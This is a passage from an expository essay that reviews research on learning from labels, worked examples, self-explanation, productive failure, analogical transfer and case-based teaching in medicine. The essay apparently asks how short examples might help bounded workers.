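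Marris and colleagues gave novices a harder task, grading the amount of fat in a liver from ultrasound images on a seven-point scale. There is no objective measure for checking these grades, so the correct answer was the average grade given by five specialists. The 90 novices began with a short explanation and a few labelled examples, then graded 400 cases over four sessions and saw the correct grade each time.

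Their average error on new cases fell by about 0.7 of a grade, but they were still nearly half a grade worse than the specialists. Almost all the improvement came early. Their error over the last 20 cases of each session averaged 1.36, 1.16, 1.11 and 1.07 grades. The drop after the first session was reliable, but the later differences could be due to chance. More cases of the same kind would probably have added little.

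Few of these studies checked whether the learning lasted. Goedegebuure and colleagues waited a week before the final test, but Jacoby and Kellman tested their students in the last training session. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* trained people to sense from the overall look of a breast X-ray that something was wrong. They viewed 6,470 images with feedback over about nine hours. Some improved, but they retained the ability poorly once they stopped seeing the images.

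### Pigeons and breast cancer

Pigeons allow a purer test of learning from labels than human novices, who always bring some language to the task and in most of these studies were also given hints. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) put each bird in a box with a touchscreen and showed it microscope images of breast tissue, half of them cancerous. The bird pecked the image and then a blue or a yellow button. One colour was correct for cancer and the other for healthy or harmless tissue. A correct choice produced food, and a wrong one brought the same image back until the bird chose correctly.

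Four birds trained on 24 full-colour images, with 144 trials a day. Their accuracy rose from 50% to 85% within 15 days. After five more days with rotated and mirrored versions, the researchers mixed in new images and gave food for either answer, so that the birds could not learn from the test itself. The birds scored 87% on familiar images and 85% on new ones. Labels alone had been enough to teach them a visual category that they could apply to new cases.

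Some of that success came from colour and brightness. Four other pigeons, trained on images in a single hue with the brightness evened out, learned the training set just as well but scored only about 70% on new images. The pathologist had also picked fairly straightforward cases.

Levenson and colleagues pooled the answers of the four single-hue birds by counting how many chose "cancer" for each image. This count separated the two kinds of tissue almost perfectly, and better than any bird did alone. But the birds had already trained on all of these images, so the result is weak evidence of how well pooling would work on new ones.

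Another group of four pigeons learned to spot microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium on a breast X-ray that can be a sign of cancer. Over the last four days of testing, they scored 84% on familiar images and 72% on new ones. The researchers noted that finding white specks on a cluttered background is much like finding seeds.

The pigeons failed when they had to judge whether a lump on a breast X-ray was malignant. After 80 days of training on 20 images, two birds scored about 80% and the other two about 60%. On new lumps they averaged 50% on the first day and 44% over the next four. They had memorised the pictures without learning any feature, such as a star-shaped edge, that tends to distinguish malignant lumps. The small number of images cannot fully explain the failure, because the birds looking for calcium specks also trained on only 20. A panel of radiologists scored about 80% on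 these lumps, so the two best pigeons would have seemed as good as the specialists if they had been tested only on the training images.

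## What worked examples teach and when they stop helping

A label tells learners the right answer but not how to reach it. That is enough for sorting chicks, but a student who has made a mistake in an algebra problem learns little from the answer at the back of the book, because the skill is in working out the steps. A worked example shows those steps too. Since the 1980s, psychologists have compared worked examples with ordinary exercises, mostly in school mathematics. They have found that worked examples usually help beginners, and have identified several conditions under which they stop helping.

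### One problem in two forms

Suppose a beginner has to find *a* in the equation (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *d*. If she has no worked solution to follow, she must remember that she wants *a* alone on one side, think of the allowed moves and judge which of them would bring her closer. She might start by subtracting *b* from both sides, which gives (*a* + *b*)/*c* − *b* = *d* − *b*. This is allowed, but it doesn't help because *a* is still inside the fraction. She has to notice this, go back to the original equation, remember what she has already tried and think of something else.

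As a worked example, the same problem takes three lines:

- (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *d*
- *a* + *b* = *cd* (multiply both sides by *c*)
- *a* = *cd* − *b* (subtract *b* from both sides)

Now she only has to compare each line with the one above it and see what changed. This leaves her enough attention to notice that the whole left side was divided by *c*, and that this is why *c* had to be removed first.

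John Sweller, an educational psychologist, developed cognitive load theory, which attributes the difference to the small number of things people can hold in mind at once. Searching for a solution uses up most of that capacity, so a student may find the answer and still not remember what kind of equation it was or which move suited it. She needs to store a schema, the general structure that this equation shares with others, along with the moves that solve it. According to the theory, studying an example leaves her more capacity to do this.

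If the theory is right, a badly laid-out example should lose its advantage, because the reader will use up her capacity piecing it together. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) describes a test of this by Tarmizi and Sweller. One group of students solved pairs of geometry problems, while another group had the first problem of each pair worked out for them. The examples, which had the diagram in one place and the explanation in another, gave no advantage on any measure, and the students who had solved everything themselves were faster on the final test. When Tarmizi and Sweller wrote the explanations into the diagrams, students learned more from the examples than from solving the problems. Ward and Sweller later found much the same with high school physics homework.

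### The first algebra experiments

Sweller and Cooper (1985) reported five experiments in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*. The first compared mathematics students in Year 9, Year 11 and university. The more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different solutions. This fitted the idea that skill in algebra consists largely of schemas for many kinds of equation.

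The other four experiments tested whether examples help students acquire those schemas. Some students solved conventional practice problems, while others studied worked examples paired with problems to solve. Studying the examples took considerably less time than solving the problems. Afterwards, the students who had studied examples solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. According to Matuschak's notes on the paper, both groups had the same study time in the fifth experiment, and the students with examples then took about half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors.

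They had no such advantage on problems with even a modestly different structure. The equation *a*/*c* + *b* = *d* shows how this could happen. It has the same letters as the earlier equation and is solved with the same two kinds of move, but only *a* is divided by *c*. A student who has memorised "multiply by *c*, then subtract *b*" may write *a* + *b* = *cd*, which is wrong because *b* must also be multiplied by *c*. It is easier to subtract *b* first.

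Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners know a limited number of schemas for particular kinds of problem, and may learn general rules only after considerable practice on a wider range. A few worked examples saved their students time and helped them avoid errors, but did not teach them algebra in general.

### The average effect

Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, combined the results of later research. They screened 8,033 abstracts and kept 43 articles, which reported 55 studies and 181 effect sizes. They measured effect size with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual students' scores are spread), with a small correction for studies with few participants.

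The average effect was *g* = 0.48 in favour of worked examples. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points and a comparison group average of 60, this effect would put the examples group's average at about 67. The University of Delaware, where Barbieri works, describes the gain as 18 percentile points, which means an average student who had studied examples would do better than about 68% of the comparison group. Most of the articles covered middle-school algebra or geometry, and the comparison group usually solved practice problems instead.

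Individual results varied widely. In a preliminary version of the analysis, which covered 40 articles and had an average effect size of 0.43, Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues reported effect sizes from −1.80 to 4.66. Of the 185 results, 41 were negative, which means students with worked examples did worse. About 94% of the variation came from something other than chance differences between samples, so the average is a poor guide to what any particular set of examples will do.

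Barbieri and colleagues looked for features that made examples more or less useful, including whether the examples were correct. Some teachers also show students a solution containing a common mistake, marked as wrong, so that they will recognise the mistake later. Studies that used only correct examples found larger gains than studies that included incorrect ones. The preliminary version had found no reliable difference, so the result may depend on which studies are included.

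*A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025), a newer review, is slightly more favorable to incorrect examples. It combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared incorrect examples with either correct examples or problem solving. The incorrect examples were more effective, but only by *g* = 0.136, or about two points on the test described above. They worked better when students had to explain the error or received an explanation of it.

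This is relevant to whether bounded workers could learn from one another's failed attempts. On average, reading about someone else's mistake seems to be no worse than the alternatives, as long as the reader also learns why it was a mistake. But that average combines comparisons with two alternatives, and only one of them, problem solving, let learners make their own mistakes.

### Reasons the example leaves out

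An example can show every step of a solution without giving the reason for any of them. In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) studied how learners deal with this. Eight students who had taken no university physics worked through the early chapters of a physics textbook. They then studied three worked examples on Newton's laws of motion while thinking aloud, before solving 19 problems.

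In one of the examples, a weight hangs from three strings that meet at a knot. The solution treats the knot as "the body" without explaining why. The knot is the right choice because all three strings pull on it and it is not moving, so the pulls must cancel out. A student who misses this can copy the equations that follow, but she will not know which object to choose when the next problem has a balloon in it.

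After the test, the researchers compared the four students who had solved the most problems with the four who had solved the fewest. The top group scored 82% overall and the bottom group 46%. The gap was wide both on problems that closely resembled the examples (96% against 62%) and on harder ones from the end of the chapter (68% against 30%).

The more successful students had explained far more to themselves. They made about 16 comments on the physics of each example, compared with about four from the others, and nearly all of these gave a reason, purpose or consequence for a step. They also noticed more readily when something puzzled them, and said they did not understand something about nine times per example, compared with about once for the others. Three of the four said they did not understand the line about the knot, while none of the less successful students said so.

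Before they saw the examples, the successful students could state no more of Newton's three laws than the others could. The researchers had divided the laws into 12 parts, and both groups stated 5.5 of them on average. While explaining the examples, the successful students added three more parts on average, and the others almost none. The successful students seem to have learned some of the theory from the examples.

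When solving problems, the less successful students typically reread about 13 lines of an example at a time, apparently looking for an equation to copy, whereas the successful students looked up a line or two. Students can also learn the wrong thing by copying. Chi and colleagues cite research by Kurt VanLehn on the arithmetic of several thousand pupils, in which 85% of the systematic errors could have come from some kind of learning from examples.

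The study had only eight students and does not show that explaining caused the success. The successful students spent 13 minutes on each example and the others about seven. Students who are more able or more interested in physics might both explain more and solve more problems. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* adds that early studies of this kind compared students who had explanations with students who had none, so the students may have learned just as much if somebody had given them the explanations. Preliminary results from that project suggested that students learn more from explanations they produce themselves.

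Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped less when they came with prompts to explain the steps. They suspected that many students had explained the steps badly, according to Learning & the Brain's *Using “Worked Examples” in Mathematics Instruction*. In one study outside mathematics, students who knew little about earthquakes gave poor explanations of what causes them, and learned less as a result. The finding about prompts is compatible with Chi's, because the students in Chi's study explained things when they saw a need to and could find an answer, whereas a prompt makes everybody explain, including those who will get it wrong.

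The reason for choosing the knot was relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, and the writer of the physics example could have stated it in one sentence. Our translator can't explain her choices about *doch* that way. She can show her rejected drafts, but the learner will have to work out the reasons, perhaps by comparing several sentences.

### Removing the steps

Beginners eventually have to solve problems without seeing the solution. Many teachers prepare them by leaving out more and more of it. Atkinson and colleagues print an example that would lend itself to this. A box holds three red balls and two white ones, and somebody draws two balls without putting them back. To find the probability of drawing red and then white, the solution takes three steps:

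1. The chance of red on the first draw is 3/5.
2. Four balls remain, two of them white, so the chance of white on the second draw is 2/4.
3. The chance of both is 3/5 × 2/4 = 6/20, or 3/10.

After studying a three-step worked example, the student might get a similar problem with the first two steps done and the third left blank. In the next problem she would do steps 2 and 3, and in the last one all three. At each stage she has only one more step to find than before, so she never faces the full search that overloads a beginner. A mentor who gradually withdraws help does something similar, but can also watch the learner and decide when she is ready for less help.

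The case for removing steps rests partly on a theory of how skills develop, which Atkinson and colleagues take from the psychologist John Anderson and his co-workers. Learners first solve a problem by comparing it with an example they know. They then form rules they can put into words, and with practice they learn to apply these rules quickly and without thinking. Eventually they remember enough problems that they can often recall a solution directly. These stages overlap. Examples are most useful in the first stage and at the start of the second, but only practice makes a skill fast and automatic.

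Direct evidence on removing steps is thinner. Only four of the 40 articles in the preliminary version of the meta-analysis included studies of it.

### When help becomes a hindrance

If a student already knows how to solve a problem, reading the solution takes up attention without teaching her anything. She may also have to reconcile the printed method with her own. Cognitive load theory therefore predicts that guidance will become less useful as people learn, and may eventually do harm. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. The educational psychologist Slava Kalyuga explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* (Chartered College of Teaching) that techniques that reduce cognitive load for beginners can have negative consequences for people who know more.

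This idea is older than the theory that made it more precise. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, dates research on expertise reversal to the mid-1990s and notes that the results fit well with a tradition from the 1960s that studied how the best teaching method depends on the learner.

In 2025, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues published *A cornerstone of adaptivity*, a meta-analysis of the effect. It covered 60 studies, with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*. It confirmed that students who know little about a subject learn more with more support.

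The evidence on worked examples in mathematics is more mixed. In *Worked Examples*, a summary of the 2023 meta-analysis, Adler reports that some studies found a larger benefit for students with less prior knowledge, some for those with more, and others no difference. Barbieri and colleagues found that examples helped whether students were learning something new or practising what they had already learned. One possible reason is that most students practising algebra at school are still beginners and have not reached the point where examples would hinder them.

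Atkinson and colleagues point out that experts also watch other experts to pick up style. An experienced translator could learn from a colleague's version of a difficult passage even though she needs no help with the grammar.

The effect makes it harder to write examples for strangers. A teacher can find out what her pupils know and cut the steps they no longer need. Someone who writes one message for many workers has to guess, and if the workers know very different amounts, detail that suits some will be wrong for others. Pointers could help, since a worker who already understands a step could skip the explanation. But the less successful physics students seldom noticed what they hadn't understood, and workers like them might skip explanations they need.

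### Trying first

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, recommends that students attempt a problem before they learn how to solve it, which is almost the reverse of starting with an example. He calls this method productive failure. Before a lesson on standard deviation, students might try to invent their own way of measuring how consistently a footballer scores. Most will fail to find the standard formula. The teacher then explains it, and the students can see what it does that their own attempts did not.

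*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies and found that students who tried problems before the lesson did better than those who had the lesson first, by an average of *g* = 0.36. *Problem-Solving Followed by Instruction*, a related work from ETH Zurich, found that the advantage was larger when teachers followed Kapur's design closely.

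*Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021) reports that ETH Zurich also tried the method in one of its courses. Students could attempt extra problems before five key lectures each semester, and about 60% of them did. In earlier years, about 55% of students had passed the course. The pass rate among those who did the extra problems was 20 percent higher, and they also got better marks. This is weak evidence because students chose whether to take part, and those who volunteer for extra work are more likely to pass anyway.

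The method's supporters acknowledge that it has limits. Tech & Learning's *Study*, an article based partly on an interview with Sinha, reports that trying first did not have the same advantage for pupils in the second and fifth grades. It also had no advantage for learning procedures, so students who only need to calculate a standard deviation do just as well if the lesson comes first. Sinha claims that students who try first better understand why the steps work and are better at applying them to a different kind of problem.

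Sweller and Cooper's students had no advantage on that kind of problem. An early failure may show ordinary students which parts of a solution need a reason, something the successful physics students worked out for themselves. A student who has tried to measure consistency by adding up the differences from the average, and found that they always sum to zero, can see why the formula squares them.

Supporters of worked examples can reply that these studies compare different things. In a typical experiment on worked examples, the comparison group solves problems and then takes the test, and nobody teaches them the method if they fail to discover it. Productive failure always includes the lesson, so its success does not show that students learn well by searching alone. Other experimenters have changed only the order of the example and the problem, and found that students learned more when the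 example came first.

The choice therefore depends on what the learner has to do afterwards. For someone who must soon carry out a set procedure, a worked example is quick and the evidence for it is good. Someone who will have to adapt the method may gain from struggling with a problem first, if she is old enough and then gets a proper explanation. But the same person needs both the struggle and the explanation, so a worker with fifteen minutes would have to fit in both and still leave time for the task.

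## Why a single example seldom transfers

In most studies of worked examples, students get the test problems soon after the examples, in the same lesson, so they have good reason to think the examples will help. Someone who faces a new problem at work usually has no such clue and has to recall the one helpful case from everything she has learned. Psychologists use the word "transfer" for applying what was learned from one case to another that looks different. Experiments since 1980 have found that people often fail to do this after a single example, even when they remember the example well.

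### The fortress and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must destroy a tumour in a patient's stomach while sparing the healthy tissue, but cannot operate. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither.

One good answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. Each ray passes harmlessly through the healthy tissue, and their effects add up where they meet. People seldom think of this; only two of Duncker's 42 subjects did, and he had prompted both.

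Before the puzzle, Gick and Holyoak's students read a story about a general who wants to capture a dictator's fortress. Many roads lead to it, all of them mined. Small groups can pass safely, but a large force would set off the mines, which would destroy the army and the villages nearby. The general divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they all reach the fortress together.

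| Fortress story | Tumour problem |
|---|---|
| The general | The doctor |
| The army | The rays |
| A fortress in the middle of the country | A tumour inside the body |
| Villages that the mines would destroy | Healthy tissue that a strong ray would destroy |
| Only the whole army can take the fortress | Only strong rays can destroy the tumour |
| A small group can pass safely but cannot win | A weak ray is harmless but has no effect |
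| Many roads lead to the fortress | (The solver has to think of this) |
| Small groups arrive together by different roads | Weak rays meet at the tumour from different directions |

A solver can start with only part of the table. She may notice just that the fortress and the tumour are both targets in the middle of something, then pair them and expect them to correspond throughout. Once she has also paired the army with the rays, she can turn "the general divided his army" into "the doctor divides the rays". She still has to adapt the idea, perhaps by using several ray machines, because a ray does not split up as an army does.

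The match is not perfect. For instance, the mines threaten the army, but nothing threatens the rays. This seems to matter little, since Mark Keane later repeated the study with that mismatch in mind and got much the same results.

### What the hint changed

Most students could apply the story when they knew they were supposed to. In one experiment, students kept the story in front of them and read that it might give them hints. Of these, 76% proposed all or part of the converging-rays solution, compared with 8% of students who had no story.

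In another experiment, Gick and Holyoak hid the connection by having 27 students memorise three stories, with the fortress story in the middle, as if for a study of memory. The students then received the tumour problem. Twelve of them also read a hint that one of the stories might help, and 11 of the 12 found the solution. Of the 15 without the hint, only three did, and two of those three said they had not thought of using the stories.

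The two groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling an average of 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. Students given the hint were not told which story to use or how, so those without it lacked only the knowledge that something they had already learned was relevant. Researchers have often compared people with and without a hint to study retrieval, the step of finding the old case in memory (Novick and Holyoak, 1991).

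These groups were small, and the two extra stories may have made the right one harder to notice. When 17 students memorised the fortress story alone, 41% had solved the problem before the hint and 76% after it. According to Pedone's (2001) summary of the early experiments, about 10% of people found the solution with no story, about 30% with the story, and roughly another 50% once they had the hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint made a significant difference.

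### Surface and structural similarity

The psychologist Dedre Gentner explains the failure by distinguishing likeness in appearance from likeness in structure. Milk resembles water in nearly every respect, a gleaming glass tabletop resembles it only in appearance, and heat resembles it only in structure, since both flow from where there is more to where there is less. The fortress and the tumour are also alike only in structure, because their parts are related in the same way but have nothing else in common.

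Gentner claims that surface similarity mostly determines which old cases people recall, but that whether a case is useful depends on its structure. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, tested this with stories rather than problems to solve. People read a large set of stories, then later read new ones and wrote down any of the originals that came to mind. Some of the new stories had characters and events like those of an original but a different plot, and others had the same pattern of causes with different characters.

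The new stories mostly reminded people of originals that looked similar. But when people judged how well a conclusion about one story would hold for another, they relied on the pattern of causes. In a further experiment, people could pick out the story with the matching structure when shown the candidates, so they had not simply forgotten the structure or failed to take it in.

Gentner and her colleagues review other research that supports this. Keane found that people recalled an earlier story about a surgeon much more often than the one about the general, although they could apply either equally well once they had it in mind. Brian Ross taught students principles of probability through stories, such as one about a drunk and his keys. When a test problem had a similar story, the similarity helped students if the problem needed the same principle and misled them if it needed a different one.

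How far surface similarity dominates is less certain. Holyoak and Koh, who also used variants of the tumour problem, found that surface and structural similarity had about equal effects on what people recalled. Gentner and her colleagues suspect that such studies understate the effect of surface similarity, because people solving a problem may think of an old case and dismiss it without mentioning it.

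Memory may work like this because comparing two cases relation by relation takes effort, and nobody could do it for everything they remember. Gentner and her colleagues describe a computer model, MAC/FAC (short for "many are called but few are chosen"), that runs a quick, crude search for candidates and then compares the structure of the few it finds. A good case that shares no obvious features with the new one may never get past the crude search.

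A learner of German has the same trouble. Having learned that *Komm doch mal vorbei* is an invitation, she will probably think of it when she reads *Das ist doch klar*, because both contain *doch*, but it doesn't help her there. She may not think of it when she reads *Nehmen Sie ruhig noch ein Stück* ("Do have another piece"), because *ruhig* literally means "calmly". Yet in that sentence too, a small word that is hard to translate turns a command into a friendly offer.

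### Comparing two stories

If people could store the structure shared by a military story and a medical problem as a schema, without the military details, they might recognise it in the medical problem. Gick and Holyoak (1983) first tried to produce such a schema from a single story. They had students summarise the story, added a diagram, or stated the principle that many smaller forces from different directions may work when a large force cannot be applied directly. None of these methods helped much.

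Two stories worked better than one. In the second, neighbours throw buckets of water one at a time at a burning shed, with no effect, until a fire chief has them stand in a circle and throw all their water at once. Students who read about the general and the fire chief, and described how the two situations were alike, solved the tumour problem more often than students who read one story, both before and after a hint. Those whose descriptions included more of the essential points, such as small forces converging at the same time, were also more likely to solve it.

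Stating the principle also helped students who had two stories, though it did little for those who had only one. FORRT's *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, a record of attempts to repeat the 1983 study, lists one replication, which confirmed this benefit.

Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether students benefited from comparing two stories or just from reading a second one. Of the students who read and compared both stories, 47% solved the tumour problem without a hint. Of those who read and summarised both without comparing them, only 16% did, no better than students who read one story. After a hint, the totals were 68% and 74%, respectively. Comparing the stories seems to have helped students notice that they were relevant, but made no difference to whether students could use them. Each group had only 19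 students, however.

In the next experiment, this benefit disappeared when students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire between the stories and the problem. The share who solved the problem without a hint fell to 11% among those who had compared the stories and 10% among those who had not, about what Catrambone and Holyoak would expect from people who had read no story. A week's delay made the results only slightly worse. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle was the change of setting, because the questionnaire encouraged students to treat each task as separate.

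Transfer was poor partly because students compared the wrong things. When asked only how the stories were alike, many wrote that a hero had saved the day, which is true but doesn't help solve the tumour problem. Catrambone and Holyoak therefore asked specific questions about the goal, the obstacle and the method, including why it mattered that the soldiers all arrived together. They also added a third case, about an aquarium, and reworded the tumour problem to mention rays reaching the tumour "all at once". With these changes, 17 of 23 students (74%) solved the problem a week later without a hint.

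That is a large improvement, but the students had three cases, detailed questions and a helpfully worded problem, and the experiment can't show which of these was essential. The wording seems to matter. In an earlier experiment with the same questions and the aquarium case, 53% of students solved the reworded problem without a hint, compared with 18% for the original wording.

### Negotiators who compared cases

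Comparison also helps people learn negotiation, a more practical skill. Beginners tend to compromise on every issue, which can leave both sides worse off than necessary. Suppose a buyer cares mostly about early delivery and a seller mostly about price. Both would do better if the buyer paid the full price and got the goods early than if they split the difference on both issues.

Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, in *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation*, found that undergraduates who learned by comparing cases proposed fewer compromises and more of the best strategies. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, found that beginners who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same two separately. The more help people had with the comparison, the more often they used the strategy in a face-to-face negotiation.

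In *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (2003) found that teams that analysed two cases separately did no better than teams with no training. Teams and individuals were about equally good at transferring what they had learned, so working in a team did not make up for the missing comparison. The teams that compared the cases were also told to identify the principle, so some of their advantage may have come from looking for one.

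Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer. They say the evidence is less consistent for other ways of getting people to think harder about an example, including the self-explanation that Chi's successful physics students practised.

### Transfer outside the laboratory

One objection is that people seem to use analogies constantly. In the 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on molecular biology lab meetings and heard the scientists draw them often. Students in an experiment, however, know little about rays or sieges and have no stake in the answer. Keane likewise warned that laboratory studies may underestimate people's ability to retrieve analogies, because participants may lack the knowledge to recognise a good one.

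But most of the analogies Dunbar heard were to similar experiments or related organisms, which shared surface features as well as structure. Someone listening at a meeting also can't count the useful cases that nobody thought of, whereas experimenters can, because they know what each student has read.

Expertise helps, though perhaps less with recalling earlier problems than with judging whether they apply. Laura Novick gave novice and expert mathematicians a new problem after showing them some that only looked like it and others that shared its structure. Both groups often thought first of the misleading problems, but the experts rejected them sooner. Laboratory experiments may even overestimate how readily people transfer an example, since students who read a story and immediately receive a puzzle may guess that the two are connected.

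### What the sender has to add

A worker who receives an example together with the task has in effect been given the hint that the example applies. Whoever chooses the example then has the difficult job of recognising that an old case fits a new task that may look nothing like it. If workers instead receive a collection of examples in advance, or are told where to find one, each of them has to recognise the match herself.

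A note saying when to use the example would help, but only if it described the structure in words that also fit later problems. "For capturing fortresses" would be useless to the doctor. A much better note would be "For when a strong force would damage what lies in its way", though the writer might not think of it until she had seen a second case. The sender may also need to supply that second case, but the fortress story alone is well over Ought's limit of 400 characters. The principle would fit, but Gick and Holyoak had little success adding it to a single story.

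The receiver can help an example transfer by comparing problems. In later experiments, people who compared two unsolved problems were better at recalling a single story they had read earlier, while solving the two problems separately did not help. A worker with two puzzling sentences might therefore do better to compare them before searching for an example.

A hint to use the wrong example can do harm. Gick and Holyoak gave ten students a version of the story in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines, and told them to try using it to solve the tumour problem. Eight of them suggested cutting a path to the tumour or inserting a tube, even though the problem ruled out an operation. Five of the ten students who had no story did the same.

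## Teaching by cases in medicine and law

Doctors and lawyers have to recognise which old case fits a new one without a hint from an experimenter. Both professions prepare beginners by taking them through many cases. Medical students traditionally learn how the body works before they see many patients, whereas American law students read judges' decisions from the start.

### From mechanisms to illness scripts

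In the 1970s, researchers at Michigan State University and McMaster University studied how expert doctors reason by watching experienced doctors and students question people playing patients. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) reports that the doctors and students worked in much the same way. They thought of several possible diagnoses within minutes, then looked for evidence for or against each, though the experts thought of better diagnoses. Success on one case was also a poor guide to success on the next, with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

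There seemed to be no general skill of diagnosis that schools could teach separately from knowledge of diseases. Some schools have tried to teach one, for example with courses on avoiding bias. In *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, Schmidt and Mamede (2020) report that these attempts had little or no effect on trainees' diagnoses.

In 1990, Henk Schmidt, Geoffrey Norman and Henny Boshuizen proposed that a doctor's knowledge changes form with experience. Students begin with chains of cause and effect. In one study, they explained the symptoms of a patient with an infected heart valve and sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, by working through the whole chain from a contaminated syringe to each symptom. Experts covered most of that chain with the single word "sepsis". Schmidt and his colleagues call this encapsulation. Experts can still unpack the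 chain when they need to. When kidney specialists faced very difficult cases, they used far more basic science than novices did, and were much more successful.

According to the theory, doctors who see more patients gradually reorganise this compressed knowledge into illness scripts. An illness script is a clinician's stored picture of a disease. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* divides it into enabling conditions (what makes the disease likely), the fault (what goes wrong in the body) and the consequences (how it shows). A script for pneumonia might look like this:

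- Enabling conditions: old age, smoking, lung disease or a recent bout of flu.
- Fault: bacteria or viruses infect the lung, and its air sacs fill with fluid.
- Consequences: over a few days, fever, chills, breathlessness, a cough with coloured phlegm and pain on breathing in. The doctor hears crackles in the chest, and an X-ray shows a white patch.

A textbook might define pneumonia as inflammation of the lung tissue, usually due to infection. That definition covers every case, including those with no fever or cough, but it describes little more than what has gone wrong in the body. A doctor cannot see inflamed lung tissue by looking at a patient, so she needs to know who tends to get pneumonia and how it usually begins.

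*What every teacher needs to know about clinical reasoning* (Eva, 2004) describes a 43-year-old woman who woke at night suddenly short of breath. Her recent sore throat, fever and chills fit the pneumonia script. But she had also coughed up blood, and that and the sudden onset suggest a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lung. Recent surgery and long periods in bed are among the enabling conditions for an embolism, so a doctor who has both scripts knows to ask about them next. Schmidt and Mamede say that doctors learn more about enabling conditions with experience, and that this knowledge plays a crucial part in expert diagnosis.

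Much of the evidence for this theory comes from asking people to think aloud or to recall a case. Norman warns that experts probably know more of everything in their field, so finding that they have richer scripts does not prove that the scripts make them experts. Experiments by Nicole Woods and her colleagues test part of the theory more directly. Participants who only memorised a disease's symptoms were less accurate after a week, while those who learned why the disease causes those symptoms stayed about as accurate as before. Knowing the mechanism seems to help people remember which symptoms belong together, even if they seldom think about it later.

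### Diagnosis by resemblance

Doctors also remember particular patients. To study this, Norman, Brooks and colleagues showed 18 doctors 100 slides of 20 common skin conditions (*Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge*, 1988). The six first-year trainees in family medicine got 44% wrong, the six general practitioners 33% and the six dermatologists 14.5%.

Typical slides accounted for about 40% of the errors in all three groups, after correcting for their smaller number. This is evidence against the idea that the dermatologists had mainly learned which features go with which disease, because they should then have mastered the typical cases first and made most of their remaining mistakes on unusual ones. Haste doesn't explain the errors, since the dermatologists spent an average of 17.5 seconds on the slides they got wrong and 7.7 on those they got right.

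In a second experiment, general practitioners rated how typical some of these slides were. At least four weeks later, they diagnosed 32 slides, half of which they had already seen. They misdiagnosed 31% of the typical slides they had seen before and 46% of those they had not. For atypical slides, the figures were 48% and 60%. A single viewing had considerably reduced errors, though only three to six doctors had rated each slide. Recognising the same photograph is also easier than seeing that a new patient resembles an old one.

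Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991), in *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, found that trainees and general practitioners did better on a new case if they had already seen one that looked like it. A case of the same disease that looked different helped less, so the benefit did not come only from having the disease in mind. The doctors chose from a list that always included the right answer, so they did not have to remember its name. The effect was still there after two weeks, and it was about as strong when doctors had to argue for alternative diagnoses as when they gave a quick first impression.

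*The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* attributes about 30% of diagnosis in the skin studies to resemblance to a particular earlier case. That is a large share, but scripts and rules could still account for much of the rest.

Resemblance can mislead, too. Eva cites work by Rose Hatala and her colleagues in which a patient's occupation, such as banker, affected how people diagnosed a later patient with the same occupation, though it had no bearing on the disease. People also responded to irrelevant likenesses in Gentner's experiments with stories. Knowing a rule may not prevent this. In *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance*, Allen, Brooks and colleagues (1988) found that when people learned rules for diagnosing skin disease, the particular examples they practised on substantially biased their accuracy.

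Norman, Young and Brooks say that an early guess can also change how a doctor interprets the evidence. If Eva's patient reminds the doctor of someone with pneumonia, he may attribute the blood to a bad cough. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) suggest that experts make mistakes on easy slides because they confuse the slides with similar cases they have seen.

Eva does not conclude that doctors should distrust resemblance. In one experiment, psychology students learned to read electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Those told both to trust a feeling of similarity and to check specific features were more accurate than those told to do only one. Students who relied on features alone found so many that they struggled to settle on a diagnosis. The best approach may depend on experience. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found that 12 medical students who had not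 yet begun clinical training did better when they relied on similarity, while more experienced trainees did better when they analysed the features.

### Trials of reflection and mixed practice

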